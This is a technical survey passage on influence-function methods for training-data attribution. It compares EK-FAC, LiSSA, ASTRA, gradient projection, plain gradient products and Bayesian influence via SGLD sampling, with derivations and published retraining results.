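Nobody can form the exact curvature matrix of a model with billions of parameters, so tests at that scale have had to rely on substitutes. In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed influence scores for two vision-language models of about two billion parameters each, including about 600 million parameters in the calculation. To check EK-FAC, they used small controlled settings where they could compute the target matrix explicitly, and found cosine similarities between 0.997 and 0.9996. At a cosine of 0.997, the component perpendicular to the target is about 8% of the vector's length.

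The agreement is close, and it held when Yao and colleagues built EK-FAC from the gradients of whole examples, which is also how they define influence. But cosine similarity ignores scale and mostly reflects the largest components. The measurement also gives no direct evidence about the two-billion-parameter models. It doesn't involve retraining either, and they name stronger validation against retraining as future work. An approximation can match its target matrix almost perfectly even if the target leaves out curvature that affects the retrained model.

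Another of their tests shows why numerical checks alone are not enough. They computed an empirical Fisher matrix from 32 examples, added damping and solved the resulting equations with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$. Rankings based on separate sets of examples were also stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993. But multiplying the query gradient by the inverse barely changed its direction (the cosine between the original and the result was 0.987), so the scores were close to a plain comparison of gradients. The 32 gradients spanned so few of the 600 million dimensions that damping determined the result in almost all of them.

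EK-FAC is less exposed to this problem because it approximates each layer's curvature as a Kronecker product of two factors. For a layer that acts once per example, 32 gradients give an empirical Fisher matrix at most 32 non-zero eigenvalues. Two factors built from the same examples can each have 32, so their product can have 1,024. Some of the additional curvature is an artefact of treating activations and gradients as independent, like the 0.24 that K-FAC assigned to weights with no gradient. EK-FAC's re-estimated eigenvalues remove such artefacts only if the sample used to re-estimate them represents the full training set well. Comparing the query gradient before and after multiplying it by the inverse curvature matrix takes very little compute and shows whether the matrix has any effect.

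Comparisons with retraining exist only for much smaller models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) found that EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining best among the scalable methods they tested on GPT-2. Sindlinger and colleagues, however, saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they applied it to compressed gradients. Retraining was too expensive for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so Heo and colleagues used EK-FAC's rankings as the reference and measured how well various ways of compressing the gradients reproduced them.

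They justified this with the GPT-2 results. Across methods and storage sizes, agreement with EK-FAC's ranking correlated with the LDS (Spearman 0.95 when the agreement measure emphasised the top 20 examples, and 0.84 when it covered the whole ranking). This reasonably supports using EK-FAC to compare compression methods, since a method that discards more information tends to do worse on both measures. It does not show that EK-FAC predicts retraining at 32 billion parameters. If EK-FAC ranks an example wrongly, a compressed version that repeats the mistake is still scored as correct.

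On the 7-billion-parameter model, Heo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which gradient coordinates to store. One kept the directions with the largest EK-FAC eigenvalues. The other started from a larger set of EK-FAC directions and used principal component analysis to account for correlations between them. With the same storage per example, the second reproduced EK-FAC's rankings better at every size tested. The model's training gradients are therefore still correlated along EK-FAC's fixed directions, and a diagonal matrix cannot represent those correlations.

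## Inverting the matrix with iterations and damping

EK-FAC's error comes from the form it assumes for the curvature matrix, so running it for longer does not help. Iterative solvers assume no such form and need only products of the matrix with a vector. They approach the exact inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP) as they run, but they converge slowest in flat directions, where the inverse is largest. Users often stop them early, which affects a score in much the same way as adding damping.

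### Two iterative solvers

The damped iHVP $s=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ is the minimum of a quadratic function,

$$q(s)=\tfrac12 s^\top(G+\lambda I)s-s^\top\nabla f,$$

because the gradient of $q$ is $(G+\lambda I)s-\nabla f$. A solver can therefore find $s$ by descending on $q$.

Conjugate gradient starts at zero and moves along $\nabla f$ to the lowest point on that line. It then chooses each new direction so that minimising along it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it reaches the solution in at most $d$ steps, and it usually gets close much sooner. The method only works if the matrix stays the same from step to step, so every step needs a pass over the full training set. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason conjugate gradient is less common for neural networks.

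LiSSA, the solver Koh and Liang used, works with small batches. It relies on the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series $1/a=\sum_j(1-a)^j$:

$$A^{-1}=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-A)^j\qquad\text{if }\lVert I-A\rVert<1.$$

Setting $A=\alpha(G+\lambda I)$ and adding one term at a time gives the update

$$s_{j+1}=s_j-\alpha\big[(\widetilde G_j+\lambda I)s_j-\nabla f\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\widetilde G_j$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a fresh random batch. The usual condition on the step size is $\alpha<1/(\mu_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* writes the update without the factor $\alpha$ on $\nabla f$. The result is then $1/\alpha$ times too large, which leaves rankings alone but spoils any prediction of magnitude.

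*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) treats LiSSA as stochastic gradient descent on $q$ and shows that, even when the step-size condition holds, it can fail to converge if the random batches are too small. Under an assumption that the paper checks empirically, a batch of about $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)/\mu_{\max}$ is enough, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(G)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Both quantities can be estimated from products of $G$ with random vectors, so no search over settings is needed. The table gives the paper's recommendations for a damping of 5.

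| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT 1.3B | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

The batch size of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake, since the formula gives about 87 with the trace Klochkov and Liu report. For language models, one ordinary text sequence is a large enough batch. On ResNet-18, batches of 100 and 200 converged faster than batches of 10, even when they averaged ten runs with the smaller batches.

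The step counts are low only because the damping is heavy. They follow the rule $2/(\alpha\lambda)$, so with a damping of 0.01, ResNet-18 would need about 67,000 steps and Mistral would need a million.

### Negative and widely spread eigenvalues

Both solvers assume the matrix is positive definite. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue larger in magnitude than the damping, $q$ has no minimum. Conjugate gradient may then step to a maximum along its search line, so a careful implementation stops when it detects negative curvature.

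In LiSSA, the component along a direction of negative curvature grows at every step. With $\alpha=0.5$, no damping and an eigenvalue of $-0.1$, the solver multiplies that component by about $10^{22}$ after 1,000 steps, which is an obvious error. An eigenvalue of $-0.001$ is more dangerous because nothing in the output looks wrong. After 1,000 steps the solver multiplies the component by about 650, whereas the exact inverse would multiply it by $-1{,}000$.

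*Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) proposes a variant, p-LiSSA, that iterates with $H^\top H$ instead of $H$. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the method converges without damping. But it converges to the inverse of the original Hessian, so directions of negative curvature still contribute with the sign reversed. Using $H^\top H$ also squares the condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest), which slows convergence.

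The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but its eigenvalues still vary widely in size. If they range from 1 to 0.001 and $\alpha=0.5$, LiSSA takes about 9,200 steps to get within 1% of the answer in the flattest direction. The standard bound for conjugate gradient gives about 85 steps for a similar reduction in error, but each step requires a full pass through the data. With 50,000 examples and batches of 50, that takes as much computation as 85,000 LiSSA steps. If the smallest eigenvalue is $10^{-5}$ instead, both methods need the equivalent of 800,000 to 900,000 LiSSA steps, but conjugate gradient has no batch noise.

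### Stopping early acts as damping

Starting from zero and ignoring batch noise, $J$ steps of LiSSA multiply the gradient's component along a direction of curvature $\mu$ by

$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big(1-\alpha(\mu+\lambda)\big)^j=\frac{1-\big(1-\alpha(\mu+\lambda)\big)^J}{\mu+\lambda}\approx\frac{1}{\mu+\lambda+1/(\alpha J)}.$$

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives the approximation on the right, which has the form of a damped inverse with an extra damping term of $1/(\alpha J)$. For $\alpha=0.5$, $J=1{,}000$ and no explicit damping, this term is 0.002.

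| Curvature | Exact inverse | After 1,000 steps | Damping of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 83 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 394 | 333 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 499 | 498 |

The solver has converged in the direction of curvature 1, but in the direction of curvature 0.001 it estimates the inverse curvature as 394 instead of 1,000. The estimate cannot exceed $\alpha J=500$ in any direction, however flat it is.

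This can mislead anyone testing different damping values. With these settings, explicit damping of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ would give almost the same scores, because the implicit damping of 0.002 is much larger than both. The scores would look robust to damping only because the solver had not run long enough for the difference to appear. Running for $5/(\alpha\lambda)$ steps keeps the shortfall below 1% even in the flattest directions, compared with about 14% under Klochkov and Liu's rule of $2/(\alpha\lambda)$.

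### Choosing the damping

Damping multiplies the undamped contribution of a direction with curvature $\mu$ by $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping strength. Contributions from directions with curvature much larger than $\lambda$ hardly change, a direction with curvature $\lambda$ loses half its contribution, and directions with curvature much smaller than $\lambda$ all get nearly the same weight, $1/\lambda$. Since damping also changes what the score predicts, a value of $\lambda$ that suits one kind of retraining may not suit another.

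The choice of damping value can matter more than the choice of solver. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) raised the damping from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ for scores computed by conjugate gradient, and the LDS tripled. The best settings differed between datasets and models, so copying a value from another paper is risky.

A large damping value can outweigh the curvature in almost every direction. Klochkov and Liu used a value of 5 for OPT, whose matrix has a trace of about 12,000, so at most 2,400 of its 1.3 billion eigenvalues can exceed the damping. The inverse still made a difference. In a test on ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, unrelated sentences generally scored as less similar with the inverse than with plain gradient similarity. The few high-curvature directions probably carry what most sentences have in common,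 and the inverse suppresses them.

A common alternative sets the damping relative to the curvature. Heo and colleagues use a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer. This adapts to the scale of the matrix, but the damping can still be large when the spectrum is skewed. If 1% of the eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are $10^{-5}$, the mean is about 0.01, so the damping is about 0.001, which is 100 times the typical eigenvalue.

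Damping can also be set from the length of training, as $1/(\eta K)$ for a run of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$. Like a truncated solver, such a run does not fully converge in directions of low curvature, and this damping approximates that effect. The ASTRA experiments described below take their damping values from SOURCE, a form of unrolled differentiation that divides training into segments. On FashionMNIST, momentum of 0.9 raises the effective learning rate from 0.03 to 0.3, and each of three segments lasts 640 steps, so the damping is $1/(0.3\times640)\approx0.0052$.

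Wang and colleagues choose the damping from the scores' own ingredients, without retraining. With $F$ the empirical Fisher matrix, they compute

$$\xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=\nabla f^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,\nabla f,$$

average $\xi$ over a set of queries, and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. The quantity is easier to interpret as a cosine. Take the vector $(F+\lambda I)^{-1/2}F^{1/2}\nabla f$, multiply it by the damped inverse, and $\xi$ is the cosine between the vectors before and after. A value near 1 means the inverse barely changes the direction, so damping may have removed the curvature information. A value near 0 means that a few flat directions have taken over.

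Across six settings, from logistic regression to a music transformer, this rule generally gave a good LDS and often came close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently. The theory behind the rule shows only that some damping helps, under assumptions that Wang and colleagues say do not always hold. The threshold of 0.5 is empirical, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

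Anyone who can retrain some models should sweep the damping $\lambda$ directly. The retrained models do not depend on $\lambda$, so the same set can be used to test every value. With EK-FAC, trying another value only changes the number added to each stored eigenvalue. An iterative solver needs more steps as $\lambda$ shrinks.

A sensible grid of $\lambda$ values covers several orders of magnitude around the mean eigenvalue, because the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls. The sweep in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* runs only from 0.005 to 0.1, a factor of 20, and could miss the peak on an unfamiliar model. The final LDS should be reported on queries that were not used to choose $\lambda$.

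### ASTRA: starting from EK-FAC and correcting it

ASTRA, the method introduced in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA. Let $P$ be the EK-FAC approximation of $G$. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start from the EK-FAC answer, $s_0=(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$.
2. Draw a batch and compute the remaining error, $e_k=\nabla f-(\widetilde G_k+\lambda I)s_k$.
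3. Rescale the error with the EK-FAC inverse and take a step, $s_{k+1}=s_k+\alpha(P+\lambda I)^{-1}e_k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few hundred iterations, then take the inner product of $s$ with each training gradient.

The rescaling in step 3, called preconditioning, lengthens the steps in flat directions. If $P$ equalled $G$, the starting point would already be exact. Otherwise, the speed of convergence depends on the error in EK-FAC rather than on the full spread of the eigenvalues.

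In the previous section's layer, whose input was $(2,1)$ or $(2,-1)$, EK-FAC gave each example a self-score of 4 instead of 2 because it ignored the correlations between weights. One full-batch ASTRA step with $\alpha=0.5$ and no damping corrects this by halving $s$, which brings the self-score to exactly 2. Real networks need more steps because EK-FAC's errors differ between directions.

The ASTRA tests used 100 queries per task and 100 random halves of each training set. Models were retrained 10 to 100 times on each half with different seeds, and their outputs were averaged before the LDS was computed.

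| Data | Model | Training examples | Retrained models | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Fully connected | 896 | 10,000 | 0.0017 |
| Parkinsons | Fully connected | 5,280 | 10,000 | 0.00091 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.0052 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 3,072 | 5,000 | 0.014 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 4,656 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
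| FashionMNIST-N | Fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 | 0.10 |

ASTRA ran for 300 iterations on GPT-2 and 200 on the other tasks. It beat EK-FAC in almost all settings and reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many of them. Both methods used the same damping, so the difference comes from the solver, although EK-FAC might have done better with damping tuned for it.

Ensembling, which averages the scores from several models trained with different seeds, each using its own gradients and curvature, often raised ASTRA's LDS to about 0.6. The largest gain over EK-FAC was on the convolutional ResNet-9, where the ensembled LDS was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes two extra assumptions for convolutions, and ASTRA's iterations correct the errors these assumptions cause.

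Averaging across models removes noise that differs between them but not errors they all share, which may be why ensembling helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after ensembling, so randomness in training was probably the main limit there. Each added model needs its own training run, EK-FAC fit and pass over the training gradients.

ASTRA was also easier to tune than plain LiSSA. The best learning rate for ASTRA was 0.01 on all four tasks tested, while the best rate for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations and LiSSA improved slowly, though the comparison followed only one query per task.

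FashionMNIST-N is the setting where training did not converge. Its labels are random for 30% of the examples, and training stops after three epochs. The short run implies a damping about 20 times that of ordinary FashionMNIST, which accounts for flat directions along which the parameters did not have time to move far.

ASTRA solves the Gauss-Newton system more exactly than EK-FAC does, but that system omits the Hessian's residual term. A better solver would therefore recover none of the accuracy lost on Hong and colleagues' early-stopped network when the Gauss-Newton matrix replaced the Hessian.

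### The signal in flat directions

ASTRA's developers also tested which directions the scores depend on. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, they reduced the damping to $10^{-4}$ and kept only the part of $s$ along EK-FAC eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-5}$. The LDS rose substantially each time they included flatter directions. The LDS also kept rising during the iterations after the steep directions had converged. The low damping exaggerates ASTRA's advantage over LiSSA, and EK-FAC's eigenvectors are only approximate, but much of the useful signal lay outside the steepest directions.

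This need not conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that more damping can triple the LDS, because damping only reduces the weight of flat directions, while projecting onto the steep directions sets it to zero. At $\lambda=0.01$, a direction of curvature $10^{-5}$ has a weight of about 100 instead of 100,000, which is still far more than the weight of about 1 for a direction of curvature 1.

### Projecting gradients into fewer dimensions

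Every new query needs the gradients of all training examples. Recomputing them requires a pass over the data, and storing them in full at half precision takes 62 GB per example for a 32-billion-parameter model. Projection methods store a short summary of each gradient instead.

Park and colleagues' TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random $d\times k$ matrix $\Pi$ and computes the score in the smaller space:

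$$(\Pi^\top\nabla f)^\top(\Pi^\top G\,\Pi+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Pi^\top\nabla L(z).$$

Random projection needs only $k$ numbers per example and a $k\times k$ inverse. It does not selectively remove flat directions, but it mixes them with steep ones in each projected coordinate. So the inverse can suppress the steep directions only if $k$ is large enough to separate them from the rest.

A larger $k$ should therefore help, yet TRAK's LDS had been observed to fall as $k$ grew. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to insufficient damping, because the projected matrix gets closer to singular as $k$ increases and TRAK's default damping is zero. At $k=8{,}192$, TRAK did poorly with low damping, but with tuned damping it had a better LDS than at smaller $k$. Comparing values of $k$ at a fixed damping can therefore make a smaller $k$ look better, even though it discards more information.

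LoGra reduces the computation needed for projection by projecting a layer's activations and backpropagated gradients separately. The projections can be random or come from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance and may discard many flat ones. Wang and colleagues found that LoGra also becomes more sensitive to damping as $k$ grows.

Heo and colleagues' one-bit method compresses much further. In each layer of the OLMo 2 models, it keeps the 262,144 EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues and divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}$. It then uses PCA to reduce these to between 256 and 8,192 coordinates, and stores only the sign of each plus a single scale per layer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 2,048 coordinates per layer take 116 KB per example. The PCA matrices take 481 GB in total, so the method saves storage only for large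 collections of examples.

On GPT-2, the one-bit method had a higher LDS at 96 KB per example than any other compression method tested had at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. Retraining without the examples it ranked highest also raised perplexity more than retraining without the other compression methods' top choices. Part of its lead over LoGra at larger sizes may come from damping, because Heo and colleagues set LoGra's damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue at every dimension.

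Rounding to one bit changes the scores little if the coordinates have similar magnitudes, and dividing by $\sqrt{\mu+\lambda}$ may help make them similar. At 96 KB, one-bit and 16-bit scores had a median correlation of 0.92 for this method but 0.09 for LoGra with random projections.

Discarding directions probably loses more. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the first stage keeps only the steepest directions, about 0.4% of those in an average layer. Heo and colleagues prove that PCA of the rescaled gradients is the best choice for a fixed number of coordinates, under their measure of error, but the discarded directions may still matter collectively.

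The skewed spectrum above has 1% of its eigenvalues at 1 and the rest at $10^{-5}$. With damping of 0.001, a steep direction contributes about a hundred times more than a flat one to an average training gradient's self-score. But there are 99 times as many flat directions, so together they contribute almost half of the score. The tests on the 32-billion-parameter model are consistent with this, since agreement with EK-FAC was still improving at the largest storage size.

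## Replacing the inverse Hessian with sampling or plain gradients

All the methods so far approximate the product of an inverse curvature matrix and a gradient. The simplest way to avoid the inversion is to take the inner product of the query gradient and the training gradient. A newer method, the local Bayesian influence function, samples parameters near the trained ones and measures whether the losses on the training example and the query rise and fall together.

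### The plain product of two gradients

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix gives

$$\mathcal I_{\text{plain}}(z)=\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

A gradient step on example $z$ with a small step size $\eta$ changes $f$ by about $-\eta$ times this product. A positive score therefore means one more step on $z$ would lower the query loss.

Leaving out the inverse Hessian can give a score the wrong sign. Suppose the curvature is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the query gradient is $(1,0.2)$ and the training gradient is $(1,-0.2)$. The plain dot product of the gradients is $1-0.04=0.96$, so the training example looks helpful, but the score with the inverse Hessian is $1-0.04/0.01=-3$, which means the example is harmful.

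The product also gives flat directions very little weight. In the earlier spectrum, where 1% of the eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are $10^{-5}$, flat directions contribute about 0.1% of an average self-score, compared with almost half under the damped inverse.

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, defend the gradient product by arguing that a deep network's Hessian may still have no inverse under light damping, while heavy damping makes the inverse resemble the identity anyway. They concede that the product may not give the exact influence but consider it a reliable guide to whether an example helps or harms. Koh and Liang's handwritten 1s and 7s are a counterexample, because restoring the inverse changed the sign of many images' scores.

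The evidence for dropping the inverse Hessian comes mostly from detecting mislabelled data. Yang and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on 150 points, 10 of them mislabelled, and the inner product of the gradients matched the influence scores almost perfectly. In a small ReLU network trained on 200 points, 20 of them mislabelled, the inner product separated the mislabelled points from the others, while the influence scores mixed them. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to errors in the inverse Hessian, but negative curvature could have the same effect. A damped Gauss-Newton matrix would also have been a stronger baseline.

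Their larger test used photographs with real labelling errors. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of training images that each method ranked as most harmful, and retrained. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The three CIFAR-10N columns are for the same images with 9%, 17% and 40% of labels wrong.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 17% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
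|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 | 90.98 | 85.97 | 59.24 | 81.93 | 82.05 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 | 90.47 | 83.25 | 59.91 | 80.89 | 81.26 |
| Plain product | 92.42 | 90.82 | 86.31 | 60.59 | 81.19 | 82.27 |
| Plain product, ensemble | 92.26 | 91.28 | 86.50 | 62.25 | 82.35 | 82.93 |

The ensemble averages the product over five copies of the network, each with a tiny fraction of its parameters randomly set to zero. The single-model product's lead over LiSSA comes entirely from CIFAR-100N. Without that dataset, LiSSA averages 87.75 and the product 87.69. The comparison also depends on how well the competitors' damping suited each dataset. But the product ran more than 100 times faster than LiSSA and EK-FAC, so it is worth recommending for this job even if it only ties with them.

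Yang and colleagues warn that the plain gradient product can fail on under-trained models, whose gradients are noisy. The product also did badly in language-model pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without every sentence containing a given grammatical construction, such as a reflexive pronoun. They tested whether the scores for a query using the construction identified the removed sentences. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and the plain product was consistently the weakest of the three gradient-based methods, including on factual queries. They used one training seed and compressed, unit-length gradients. They also cite fine-tuning experiments in which the identity matrix and EK-FAC often performed equally well.

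The plain gradient product is a sensible first pass for finding bad labels. For other purposes, it is a baseline that a curvature method should beat to justify its extra computation.

### Influence as a covariance

The local Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues introduce in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaces the single trained model with a distribution over nearby models. With $J$ the average training loss, the distribution, called the local posterior, is

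$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\tau J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^\star\rVert^2\Big).$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the distribution favours a low training loss. It equals $n$ in ordinary Bayesian inference, but in practice users tune it. The localisation strength $\gamma$ penalises distance from the trained parameters.

Taking weight $\epsilon$ off example $z$ multiplies the density by $e^{\epsilon\tau L(z,\theta)}$, up to normalisation. Differentiating the average of $f$ under this new density at $\epsilon=0$ gives

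$$\mathcal I_{\text{Bayes}}(z)=\tau\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\theta),L(z,\theta)\big).$$

An example gets a high score if the parameter changes that raise its loss also tend to raise the query's loss. Kreer and colleagues use the opposite sign. For qualitative comparisons, they also replace the covariance with a correlation so that examples whose losses vary widely do not dominate.

To connect this with the classical formula, suppose $\theta^\star$ is a local minimum and approximate the training loss as quadratic there. The local posterior is then a Gaussian centred on $\theta^\star$ with covariance $(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, provided that matrix is positive definite. Approximating $f$ and $L$ as linear gives

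$$\mathcal I_{\text{Bayes}}(z)\approx\tau\,\nabla f^\top(\tau H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\nabla f^\top\Big(H+\frac{\gamma}{\tau}I\Big)^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

This is the influence function with damping $\gamma/\tau$. If $H$ is invertible, the damping and the higher-order corrections vanish as $\tau$ grows, leaving the classical formula.

The covariance needs no inverse, so it is still defined when the Hessian is singular. It can also respond to curvature that the Hessian misses. Suppose a single parameter has average loss $\theta^4$ and is trained to $\theta^\star=0$, where the query loss and the training example's loss both have slope 1. With $\tau=200$ and $\gamma=1$, the damped formula gives 200, because the Hessian is zero and only the damping of 0.005 limits the score. The covariance gives about 4.7, because the fourth-power loss keeps the samples close to zero. The derivative of the exact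 minimum is infinite here, so neither score matches it.

### The sampler

Computing the covariance exactly would require an integral over all parameters, so Kreer and colleagues estimate it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start at the trained parameters, $\theta=\theta^\star$.
2. Record the loss of every training example to be scored and of every query.
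3. Compute the average gradient $\hat g$ on a random batch of training data.
4. Update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac h2\big(\tau\hat g+\gamma(\theta-\theta^\star)\big)+\xi$, where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $h$ in each coordinate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times in each of several independent chains, discarding the first draws if the chain needs time to settle.
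6. Compute the covariance between each example's recorded losses and each query's.

The method works for any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. It can also use the same draws to score every training token against every query token.

Unlike EK-FAC's bias, the sampler's random error shrinks with more draws, but slowly. With 400 independent draws, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.05. Successive SGLD draws are not independent, so the real error is larger and can hide weak influences.

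### Retraining results and cost

Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-9 with two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They retrained on 100 random subsets per setting and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The Bayesian score had a slightly higher LDS than EK-FAC for smaller training sets and a slightly lower one for larger sets, where the difference was within the margin of error. Both consistently beat TRAK and the plain gradient product.

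The design of the test makes this result hard to interpret. The LDS normally correlates predicted and actual losses across retrained models for one query, but the formula in the paper's appendix correlates them across queries for one retrained model. A method can do well on that measure by predicting which test images are difficult, even if it cannot predict how a change in the training data affects them. The scores also came from a network trained for eight epochs, while the retrained networks were trained for only one. EK-FAC used damping of just $10^{-8}$, and a better choice of damping might have improved its results considerably.

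The LDS varied substantially between seeds, but the methods agreed closely within each seed. Kreer and colleagues suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

The method did worse on a language model. For a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the LDS was 0.110 for the Bayesian score, 0.198 for the plain product and 0.221 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide hyperparameter search. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler's settings, though restricting it to the attention weights may also have lowered the score. The ICLR 2026 abstract describes the retraining results as state of the art. That claim is too broad, because the method tied on one small image classifier and did worse on the only language model tested.

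Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of examples to score. On the ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the sampler. On the largest Pythia models in the benchmark, the sampler was about 100 times faster at scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries, with the same peak GPU memory. Much of EK-FAC's time went to fitting its factors to a million text samples, whereas the sampler's gradient steps used at most 64,000 sequences. A smaller fitting set would narrow the gap, and so would more queries, because EK-FAC can reuse its factors. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain models of this size, so the benchmark measures only speed.

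The sampler needs a lot of compute when there are many candidates, because every draw needs a forward pass on every example. Scoring the five million sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' test with 2,000 draws would take ten billion forward passes. In their ICLR slides, Kreer and colleagues report reaching about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, and list the choice of hyperparameters as an open question.

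### Holding the sampler near the trained parameters

Kreer and colleagues say the method suits non-convex losses and checkpoints from any point in training. The covariance is defined in these cases, but it describes the trained model only if the samples stay near that model. The localisation that keeps them near it acts like damping. The table gives the equivalent damping for their experiments and how far the samples would spread along a flat direction once the sampler has settled.

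| Experiment | $\tau$ | $\gamma$ | Equivalent damping, $\gamma/\tau$ | Spread, $1/\sqrt\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Pythia 14M, Wikipedia | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 | 0.0045 |
| Pythia 2.8B, the Pile | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| Pythia speed benchmark | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.058 |

These are large damping values. The ASTRA experiments used 0.014 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, about 3,600 times less. The equivalence is only approximate, because Kreer and colleagues also use a version of SGLD that rescales each parameter's steps.

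Heavy damping may explain one disagreement between the Bayesian score and EK-FAC. Images of oranges were helpful for a photograph of a lemon under the Bayesian score but harmful under EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that, with their settings, the Bayesian score reflects broad categories such as fruit but misses finer distinctions.

In the speed benchmark, the chains were also too short for the plain sampler to converge. Along a flat direction, each step removes a fraction $h\gamma/2$ of the displacement, so with $h=5\times10^{-6}$ the effect of the starting point takes about 1,300 steps to fade. Each chain ran for only 500 steps, all of which were kept. Stopping early holds the parameters closer to their starting point than the chosen $\gamma$ implies, as it does with an iterative solver.

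Weak localisation creates the opposite problem, as in the network with two weights and output $w_1w_2$. At $(0.5,0.5)$, where training stopped early, an equivalent damping of 0.3 is enough to make the damped Hessian positive definite. But the training loss still decreases towards a better fit, and the local posterior peaks at about $(0.93,0.93)$. For large $\tau$ the samples concentrate there, so the score describes a nearly converged network. Moving the peak back to $(0.58,0.58)$ requires an equivalent damping of 5, ten times the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue at $(0.5,0.5)$.

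Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report the same dilemma in Pythia-1B. They use localised SGLD to measure how tightly the data constrain the parameters, not to compute influence, but their criticism applies to the sampler in general. With standard localisation, the draws moved each weight by several times its magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws followed the localising Gaussian prior and carried no information about the training loss.

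That second case removes the reason to sample for an influence score. If the draws come from the Gaussian alone, the covariance is approximately $\nabla f^\top\nabla L(z)/\gamma$, which is the plain gradient product but takes much more compute to obtain by sampling.

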